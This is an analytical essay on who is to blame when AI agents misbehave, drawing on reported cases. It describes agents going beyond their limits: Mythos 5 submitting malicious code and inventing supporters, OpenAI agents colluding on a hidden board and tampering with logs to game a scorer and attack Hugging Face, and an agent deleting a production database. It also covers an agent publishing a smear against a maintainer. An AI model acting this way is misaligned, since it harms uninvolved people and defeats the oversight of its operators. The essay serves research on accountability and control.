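In May, Grok gave CNBC and Tufekci opposite answers about whether someone had programmed it to promote "white genocide". Its answer to CNBC was no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Its answer to Tufekci was yes, and it supplied the purported instruction, which ordered it to accept the narrative "as real" and to raise it even when the question was unrelated. The text closely matches Grok's replies and may be genuine. But a model that can read dozens of its own strange posts, and other people's theories about them, could also generate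 a matching instruction, as Platformer warned its readers. Without the original wording from xAI, there was nothing to check the text against.

Asking the model for its instructions many times in fresh conversations helps show whether a reported instruction is real, because a real one should come back in the same words while an invented one will tend to vary. In February several users reported the same sentence. This check can still fail if the model searches the web and finds the first user's post.

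Leading questions make Grok's answers about its own instructions even less reliable. A customer paying $300 a month for Grok 4 Heavy asked for its system prompt, and Grok said it was unable to show it. The customer then asked whether its instructions forbade sharing the prompt, and Grok answered "Yes". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison first treated this as a sign of secrecy. He later added two corrections, saying that the screen may have failed to display the prompt's formatting and that the text another user had extracted might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search.

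The press still confused the bot with the company. CNN opened its May report by saying that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee". Further down, the article shows that the phrase comes from a reply that Grok generated under xAI's post and that included the words "just following the script". In its own statement, xAI referred to a modification. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) made the reverse mistake in its first sentence by saying that Grok blamed the unsanctioned changes.

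xAI makes this confusion easy, because its staff publish statements through the same account that carries the model's replies. On July 8 that account announced that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Czopek attributes the sentence to Grok, while NPR more carefully credits the official Grok account. The people deleting the posts were almost certainly staff. The habit has lasted. In August 2026, the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributed to the bot the explanation that an outsider had slipped instructions into its input, and the article's summary repeated the explanation as fact.

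### The rogue employee

Blaming an employee was partly an improvement on blaming the AI. Grok talked about South Africa in May because a person had told it to, not because it had developed its own obsession with the subject. But blaming the employee does not explain who had given this person access to a live bot, or why xAI had not closed the gap after February.

Limits on staff, like limits on an agent, can be given as instructions or enforced. xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its review of prompt changes. Either the software let one person skip the review, which means the company had built a weak control, or the person had the authority to override it, in which case "rogue" is hardly the right word.

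The explanation could be true both times. Young companies in a hurry often let engineers make changes on their own, and Babuschkin explicitly denied that Musk was involved in the February edit. The suspicion about Musk in May rests on his opinions and the timing, which are weak evidence. xAI could have settled much of this. It knew when the edit was made to within minutes, so it presumably had a dated log of who changed the configuration, what they changed and why. It could have published the person's role and the missing approvals without naming them. CNN asked whether the employee had been suspended or dismissed and got no reply before publication.

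By July, members of the US Congress were calling the episodes "a pattern." Their letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), also finds "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI reviews its models before release. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors about Grok's safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court had tested his claims when he filed them. If they are true, xAI's managers were more responsible for the problems than any one engineer.

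xAI blamed its own update for Grok's hate speech in July 2025. But Neumann and colleagues, who study system prompts, write that the company blamed "unauthorized changes", an explanation that belongs to a different episode.

### What became of the promises

In May xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement.

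The checks and monitoring xAI had promised performed poorly in July. Less than two months after the promise, an update carrying discarded instructions reached the live bot late at night. The review either missed the instructions or did not cover that part of the code. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but the bot stayed online until mid-afternoon in California.

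Outsiders can more easily check whether a company publishes its prompts, and for some months xAI was more open about them than most of its rivals. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full system prompts for several Grok products, and found no similar openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

But the prompts xAI published did not always match the ones Grok ran. Willison searched the published prompts' history for the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI had blamed for the July posts, and did not find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to automate this. Anyone who relied on the public files on July 8 would have blamed the weekend's edit and could not have found the older lines.

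Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that stretches evolutionary theory into an argument for ethnic nationalism. In late October and early November 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92. About a week later it gave 70 to 75 every time, while the same model accessed through the API still averaged about 25. Musk had shared a post on November 7 about an update to Grok's prompts, but the researchers found no official record of the change.

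By February 2026, the scores had changed again. The web version of a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had averaged about 72 in late November but now returned zero in 13 of 15 runs, while the API version stayed at 75. Scarso and colleagues interpreted the zeros as a malfunction rather than a change of opinion. The prompt may not have been the cause, but users still got very different answers from the same named model. A replay through the API, like the one by the New York Times, may therefore not reproduce what people saw on X.

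The public files cannot explain that second shift. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that its prompt collection was last updated on November 18, 2025, several days before the researchers recorded the high scores. Other xAI projects on the page had been updated that same month. The company has since moved on to Grok 4.7, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists as its current model. It would be odd if xAI had left its instructions unchanged all that time, since it rewrote them repeatedly in a single week of July 2025. Willison (2026) in April called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

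xAI has not given up publishing altogether. In 2026 it released the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the system prompt. But Willison found that the code had arrived as a single upload with no earlier versions, so readers could see the instructions but not how staff had changed them.

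## An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer, and its anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh, who did not know who was running it. Six days later, someone came forward as the operator but did not give a name. Most of what the public knows comes from the agent's posts, its activity on GitHub and Shambaugh's four-part account.

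### The refusal and the post

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they began to require a human who understood each contribution. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a small change that it said made one operation 36% faster. Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026* that the task was labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had left it undone so that a new programmer could learn from it, and he rejected the agent's change because the task was meant for people. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth having.

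The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some of the details were invented. It then linked to the post under the closed request. In a log from the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described this as a "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

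Shambaugh, the target of the attack, roughly estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion. His estimate is consistent with how little someone who read only the blog would know. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, and admitted that an AI tool had generated them.

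### Who was behind the attack?

The agent might have acted alone. Its operator might have ordered the attack or approved it. Or there might have been no agent, only a person writing under its name, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

The GitHub record is good evidence that the attacker was not a person posing as an AI agent. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, which hardly anyone could keep up by hand. The attack came eight hours into that period. The research and the long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them, and the prose had the usual marks of generated text.

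But the record shows little about whether the operator gave an order. Someone could have typed "write a post about this guy" in five seconds, and the public activity would have looked the same. Shambaugh took the 59 hours as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but they mainly show that software was running the account. After the security writer Schneier (2026) reposted Shambaugh's summary in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Even the prompt wouldn't settle the matter, because an operator can also steer an agent with live messages.

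The agent's log is slightly more informative, because it includes mishaps as small as a wrongly formatted link but no order from a person. However, the model that wrote the log could have left out such an order.

An operator might have ordered the attack for attention or as a prank. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably profiting from the attention. The apology and the lack of further attacks don't fit a prank very well. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the refusal personally. She thought the attack didn't sound like the agent's other posts.

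After the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. That leaves, in his judgment, a one-in-four chance that a person was behind the attack, but the summary at the top of his series still says that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" it.

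Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, since either way anyone can now produce a smear with little effort and hide its origin. That is true for the next target, but less true for whoever has to prevent the next attack, because the threat of punishment may deter a person who would order an attack but will have less effect on an operator who never expected one. That operator needs a control that stops the agent from publishing without approval.

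### What the operator said

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. Its job was to find and fix bugs, check GitHub for replies on a timer, and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said the only guidance they gave after the backlash was "you should act more professional".

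The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Between those two denials, however, the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, taken literally, is an admission. The word "not" is probably missing, given the denials on either side and the other typing errors.

Outsiders can't check this account. The operator published it on the agent's website, which is good evidence that they controlled the site, but someone with that access could also have uploaded the attack themselves. Shambaugh had no private messages and no activity logs beyond GitHub, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their own part.

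Some details support the operator. The statement has misspellings and wandering sentences, unlike the agent's posts, and curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. These differences suggest that the operator didn't type the attack, but the operator could still have ordered it. The agent also wrote that it didn't receive guidance to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But it claimed at the same time to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The comment is also hardly independent evidence, because the operator writes the agent's instructions.

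### How a personality file can lead to an attack

OpenClaw feeds the model a plain text persona file called SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes it as setting out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. The file is part of the agent's configuration, though it reads like a character sketch.

The default file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In MJ Rathbun's version, the agent is instead "a scientific programming God". Its instructions are to have strong opinions, push back against anyone who tries to "bully or intimidate" the agent, and champion free speech. Its "Only Real Rule" starts with "Don't be an asshole" and ends with "Everything else is fair game".

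The file doesn't mention Shambaugh or attacks on critics, but a language model continues the text it is given in a way that fits. After the refusal, that text would have included a description of a brilliant programmer who never backs down and a message turning the agent away for being an AI. In the stories and forum arguments that models learn from, such a character rarely accepts rejection quietly. The agent also had the means to act: a website, access to GitHub's records, standing instructions to blog, and an operator who didn't want it to ask first.

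This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A replay test could present the same refusal 100 times with MJ Rathbun's file and 100 times with OpenClaw's default. Suppose the agent published an attack in 20 runs with the custom file and in one run with the default:

(0.20 − 0.01) / 0.20 = 0.95

About 95% of the attacks would then have needed the custom file, but four out of five runs with that file would have ended without an attack. The file's author could therefore be the main cause of the attack and still be honestly surprised by it. If the default file led to 15 attacks instead of one, the share would fall to 25%, and the model, the tools or the default text would explain much more. Before he had seen the custom file, Shambaugh described how default phrases such as "have opinions" might have been enough to cause the attack.

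Outsiders can't run this test properly. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify which one wrote the attack. The file became public about a week later, and the agent could have changed it in the meantime, since the file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it.

It is also unclear who wrote the most combative lines. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent could plausibly have changed there, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kinds of posts that got upvotes. But the free-speech passage misspells "amendment", and Shambaugh singles it out as sounding distinctly human. The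 file also required the agent to tell its user about any change to it, so either the agent broke that rule, the operator missed the message, or the agent didn't add the lines.

If the operator's account is true, anyone who accuses them of ordering the attack is blaming them for something the agent chose. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, calls the configuration "very tame", and one can read the ban on being an asshole as a limit in the instructions that the model broke. This is a decent defence against a charge of malice but a poor one against a charge of negligence, because the operator gave an agent with a combative personality a public website and told it not to ask before responding. An enforced limit, such as required approval before each post, would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack regardless of what the file said or who wrote it.

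The operator is most clearly responsible for what happened after the attack. They knew about the negative reaction, but left the attack online and kept the agent running for six more days. They could have switched the agent off or removed its access to the website, although the agent argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

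### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

People argued over whether the agent MJ Rathbun had acted alone, but many observers had assumed that the agents on Moltbook were doing so. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post, and screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion soon spread around the world. Meta bought the site in March, according to *Governance by Design* (2026).

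The security firm Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 each, and that people could post as agents by sending a simple web request. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site had no way to tell whether an agent was AI or "just a human with a script". The ratio alone doesn't show who wrote the posts, since one person can own 88 agents without writing or directing any of their posts.

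In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, at intervals of at least four hours on Moltbook. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, while an account that posts several times in ten minutes and then not for two days scores above 1. Li treats scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

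Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made the site famous:

| Theme | What Li found about its origin |
|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | An account with irregular timing |
| "Crustafarianism", the crustacean religion | An account with irregular timing |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | An account with irregular timing |
| Manifestos against humanity | An account in the middle range; the theme's share of posts fell sevenfold after an outage |
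| Agents writing about "my human" | Wording that the site's own instruction file suggested |
| Secret languages | Unclear |

This falls short of proving that people wrote the posts. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. An agent can post on a regular schedule even when its owner dictated the text, and it can post irregularly because its server keeps failing. His main check uses the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. He reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. Elsewhere in the paper, he contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular accounts to timer-driven agents resuming before their owners did.

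The evidence about the screenshots is more direct. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who found that several of the most widely shared ones either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

Shambaugh cites Li's figures as evidence that a person might have written the attack on him, describing them as an estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans masquerading as bots. But Li counted accounts, not activity, and an irregular rhythm could at most suggest that someone was prompting an agent. Shambaugh adds that he is unsure which kind of human involvement the figure reflects.

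### When nobody can name the operator

Shambaugh wrote early on that finding out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on is impossible. The program's design does make it difficult. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, with no central server between user and agent. MJ Rathbun's operator had also spread the work over several model providers so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing. A court might find out more than a volunteer could, since GitHub or a model provider may hold sign-up or payment records, but few people will go to court over a blog post.

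*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applied a 20-question checklist to OpenClaw and this incident, and found 17 of the 20 conditions that they believe make accountability unachievable. They point out that earlier research on blaming AI assumed that people knew who the human operator was. Here the agent was the only actor anyone could see, so observers had nobody else to blame. They also stress that the agent passed as human, but this is less convincing because its attack post complained about the treatment of AI agents, and Willison had noticed the crab and lobster emoji in its profile. People knew it was probably an AI, but they didn't know who operated it.

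Anonymity also makes it hard to clear an operator who is telling the truth. Full logs might show that the operator never ordered the attack, but they might also reveal who the operator is. Anyone can also sign a message with the agent's name. ma.tt's *Misaligned PRs* (2026) reproduces an indignant message signed "MJ Rathbun" that may well be a person's joke, because it misspells "campaign" and "whether", which language models rarely do. On Moltbook, even an agent's owner could be mistaken about who was posting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that exposed access keys let outsiders edit an agent's posts or secretly give it instructions.

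Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator, and identifiers for agents are one way to do that. With an identifier, he would have known who the operator was, but he would still have had to ask what the operator had told the agent.

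## Incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions

MJ Rathbun's operator may have been telling the truth, but nobody outside could check. In July 2026, another AI agent attacked an open-source software project, and this time the operator had full transcripts. The operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and it had not asked for the attack. The agent's configuration mattered, but it does not fully explain what the agent did.

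### What AISI's staff set up and what the agent chose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. They deliberately left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous behaviour. They didn't tell the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, the prompt also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution.

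In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. The worst run involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the prompt contained the mistake. The model first tried permitted methods, then decided that a public software project might offer a way in. It submitted malicious code to the project, whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test, and invented people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An outside developer examined the code safely and warned the maintainers, who never accepted the code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model was still pressing them when it used up its budget of text and the run ended. AISI found no resulting harm.

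The Record reported that the agent did all this "without human instruction". This is accurate for the deception, but people had instructed the agent to break into a network. In the same sentence, The Record wrote that the agent "planted" malicious code in the project, when it had only tried to. Willison attributed the act to the operator instead, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

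The figures don't support an explanation based on configuration alone. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If the model made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten out-of-scope runs. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies, because the runs were not fully independent (one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used) and the faulty prompts may have been more common among Mythos 5's runs.

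Those prompts probably made things worse, since a model that sees no permitted solution has more reason to look for a forbidden one. But AISI says that agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that in 7 of the 10 runs with the mistaken ban, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway.

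### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, much of the blame would fall on a test that mixed a simulated network with the real internet. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used something close to a replay test to check this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

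An agent on a long task regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

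With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. It took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", but say their evidence about its cause is indirect because they lack information about the model's training.

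The researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, or 12%. That is alarming in a model with such an explicit order in front of it. But the rate had been 100% without the order, so the same result also shows how much a few words from the operator could change:

(1.00 − 0.12) / 1.00 = 0.88

About 88% of the attacks would not have happened with the ban in place, though this estimate comes from only 25 replays and its 95% interval is roughly 69% to 97%. A ban in the system prompt from the beginning might have worked even better, but someone at AISI would have had to anticipate the attack to forbid it.

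Anthropic's own replays seem at first to contradict AISI's, in which a reminder about real people made no difference. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people.

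Timing probably explains most of this. AISI added its information when the model was about to submit the code. When Anthropic restarted the model from the middle or late stages of the attack, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". The edits also differed, since Anthropic put the worry into the model's own reasoning while AISI added facts that the model could explain away. An operator's warning therefore needs to come early. Once an attack has begun, only an enforced limit, such as cutting the connection, is likely to stop it.

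Anthropic and AISI both had something to gain from their interpretations. Anthropic called the conduct of the model it had built "a severe form of dishonesty", but added that the safeguards on its general-release model Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately. That may be true, and it shifts some of the blame to the people who turned the safeguards off. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a different Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI benefits if the model looks like the main problem, yet it admitted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

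### The same task with other models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to find out how much depended on the model. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
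|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The set-up was the same for all eight models, so the spread from 0% to 60% comes mostly from differences between them. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into difficulties rather than out of restraint, so it might attack more where attacking is easier.

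The newer Claude models look much better, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI isn't sure, because these models also suspected that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

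In four other incidents, people had given the model the false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An agent that attacks a target because its operator said it was simulated has departed much less from its instructions than one that invents the simulation to excuse itself. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning during its incident, which the false instruction may therefore not fully explain.

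### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

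The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

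OpenAI set the task and the scoring, which gave the agents a reason to cheat, but it did not tell them to organise or to attack another company. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and one refused outright after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious, so the configuration left the agents some choice.

The message board also makes it harder to tell who decided what an agent did. An agent that followed a plan it read there was acting on another agent's idea, not on OpenAI's instructions or an idea of its own. Replaying that agent without the messages could show how much they influenced it, but the tester would then have to find out what influenced the agents that wrote them. Blaming "the AI" treats all the agents alike, though a few may have started a plan that hundreds later joined.

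Investigators also need records that the agents can't alter. Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The operator influences the evidence too. OpenAI hosted the investigation and defined the period of the incident as July 7–13. However, METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine what safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They could take weeks or months.

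Like xAI with Grok, OpenAI had both built and run the model, so it could not blame a supplier. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the harm was foreseeable. The state's law bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The cheating began within hours and continued for days, which helps the state's case because OpenAI had time to notice. OpenAI's best answer is probably that few people would have predicted that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise themselves.

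### PocketOS and the access an agent has

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, which held the live records that the company and its customers used.

The database was deleted because the agent issued the command and the access available to it was enough to carry the command out. Both causes were necessary, as with the kettle shop's new rule and memory note.

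Of the two causes, the agent's access is easier to fix than the model's choices. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never choose a destructive command, but an operator can give a coding agent credentials that don't allow deletion, require a person to confirm deletions, and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. Access includes any credential the agent can find, even one nobody meant it to use. AISI gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools, but few coding tasks require permission to delete a company's live data.

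### The responsibility gap

If an agent does something that nobody ordered or expected, it may seem that nobody deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this about learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In his view, people are fairly to blame for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control, he argued, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned rather than on rules that someone wrote. Nor can the machine itself bear responsibility. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

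Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. A language model does most of its learning before an operator runs it, but the operator still can't predict what it will do by examining it.

Several facts in the AISI case support him. Nobody instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI says it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Open internet access and disabled filters were common in such evaluations. Anthropic published the first of its own incidents on July 30, two days after AISI shut down its runs, so AISI could not have learned from that announcement in time.

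Critics reply that the people who deployed the agent chose the risk. They didn't need to predict the particular act, just as someone who leaves an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground doesn't need to know which child it will bite. People who can't control a model can still control what it can reach. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, had not built live monitoring for this one, and admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open access "quickly enough" as models improved. The PocketOS incident supports the reply even more clearly, because people have known for decades that any program or employee with permission to delete a database may do so by mistake.

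Much of the disagreement depends on how narrowly one describes the act. AISI probably could not have foreseen that an agent would invent people to vouch for its code, but it could have foreseen that an agent told to break into one network, with internet access and the filters turned off, might attack something else. Matthias's argument is plausible for the narrow description but weak for the broad one, and preventing the harm only required foreseeing what the broad one describes.

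The reply also has limits. It makes AISI's staff responsible for running a risk, not for lying to a maintainer. If they are blamed for the risk, every laboratory that used the same settings deserves equal blame, including those whose agents behaved well. Blaming AISI for the outcome would partly mean blaming it for bad luck. A risk can also be worth taking. AISI ran its tests to discover dangerous behaviour before such models spread, so a fair critic would ask whether it could have learned as much with tighter controls. AISI evidently thinks it could have learned enough, because it now requires staff to justify internet access and is building finer controls into these tests. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

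Operators who read these reports will find it harder to claim surprise. But they could still be surprised if models behave well only when they suspect a test. An operator might choose a model because it scored 0% in a trial like AISI's and give it reasonable access, only for it to attack someone. That operator would have a much better excuse than AISI had in July, and the developer would have to explain how far it had encouraged people to trust the score.

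## Experiments on whom people blame, the AI or the humans behind it

In experiments, people usually blame somebody for what a learning machine does, though Matthias thought that in some cases nobody would deserve the blame. Whom they blame depends heavily on who seems to have chosen the method.

### The bank-hacking experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional crime. A user named Henry Brown talks to a popular AI system, which then breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the losses would have been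 without Brown and without the AI. The ratings for Brown and the AI did not have to add up to 100.

In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45. They mentioned intentions or foresight in 26% of their explanations for the ratings, the AI's autonomy in 20% and rule-breaking in 18%.

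The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. Some participants read that Brown had told it to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. Others read the vague request from the first study. The rest read that Brown had only told the AI about his political plans and his hope of funding a campaign, and that the AI had concluded by itself that money would increase its influence. A third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank.

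| What participants read | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses hacking | 93.9 | 25.9 |

Participants blamed Brown 39 points more than the AI when he named the crime and the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the method, they blamed it 24 points more than him. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no measurable difference. Oddly, Brown still got a blame rating of 49.4 for telling a chatbot about his campaign. Participants may have felt that he started what followed, or marked the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

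When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though they thought the losses were about as unlikely without him (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22). Blame therefore did not simply follow their judgments of what would have happened otherwise. Even if a replay test accurately measured an edit's effect, people might still blame someone other than the person who made the edit.

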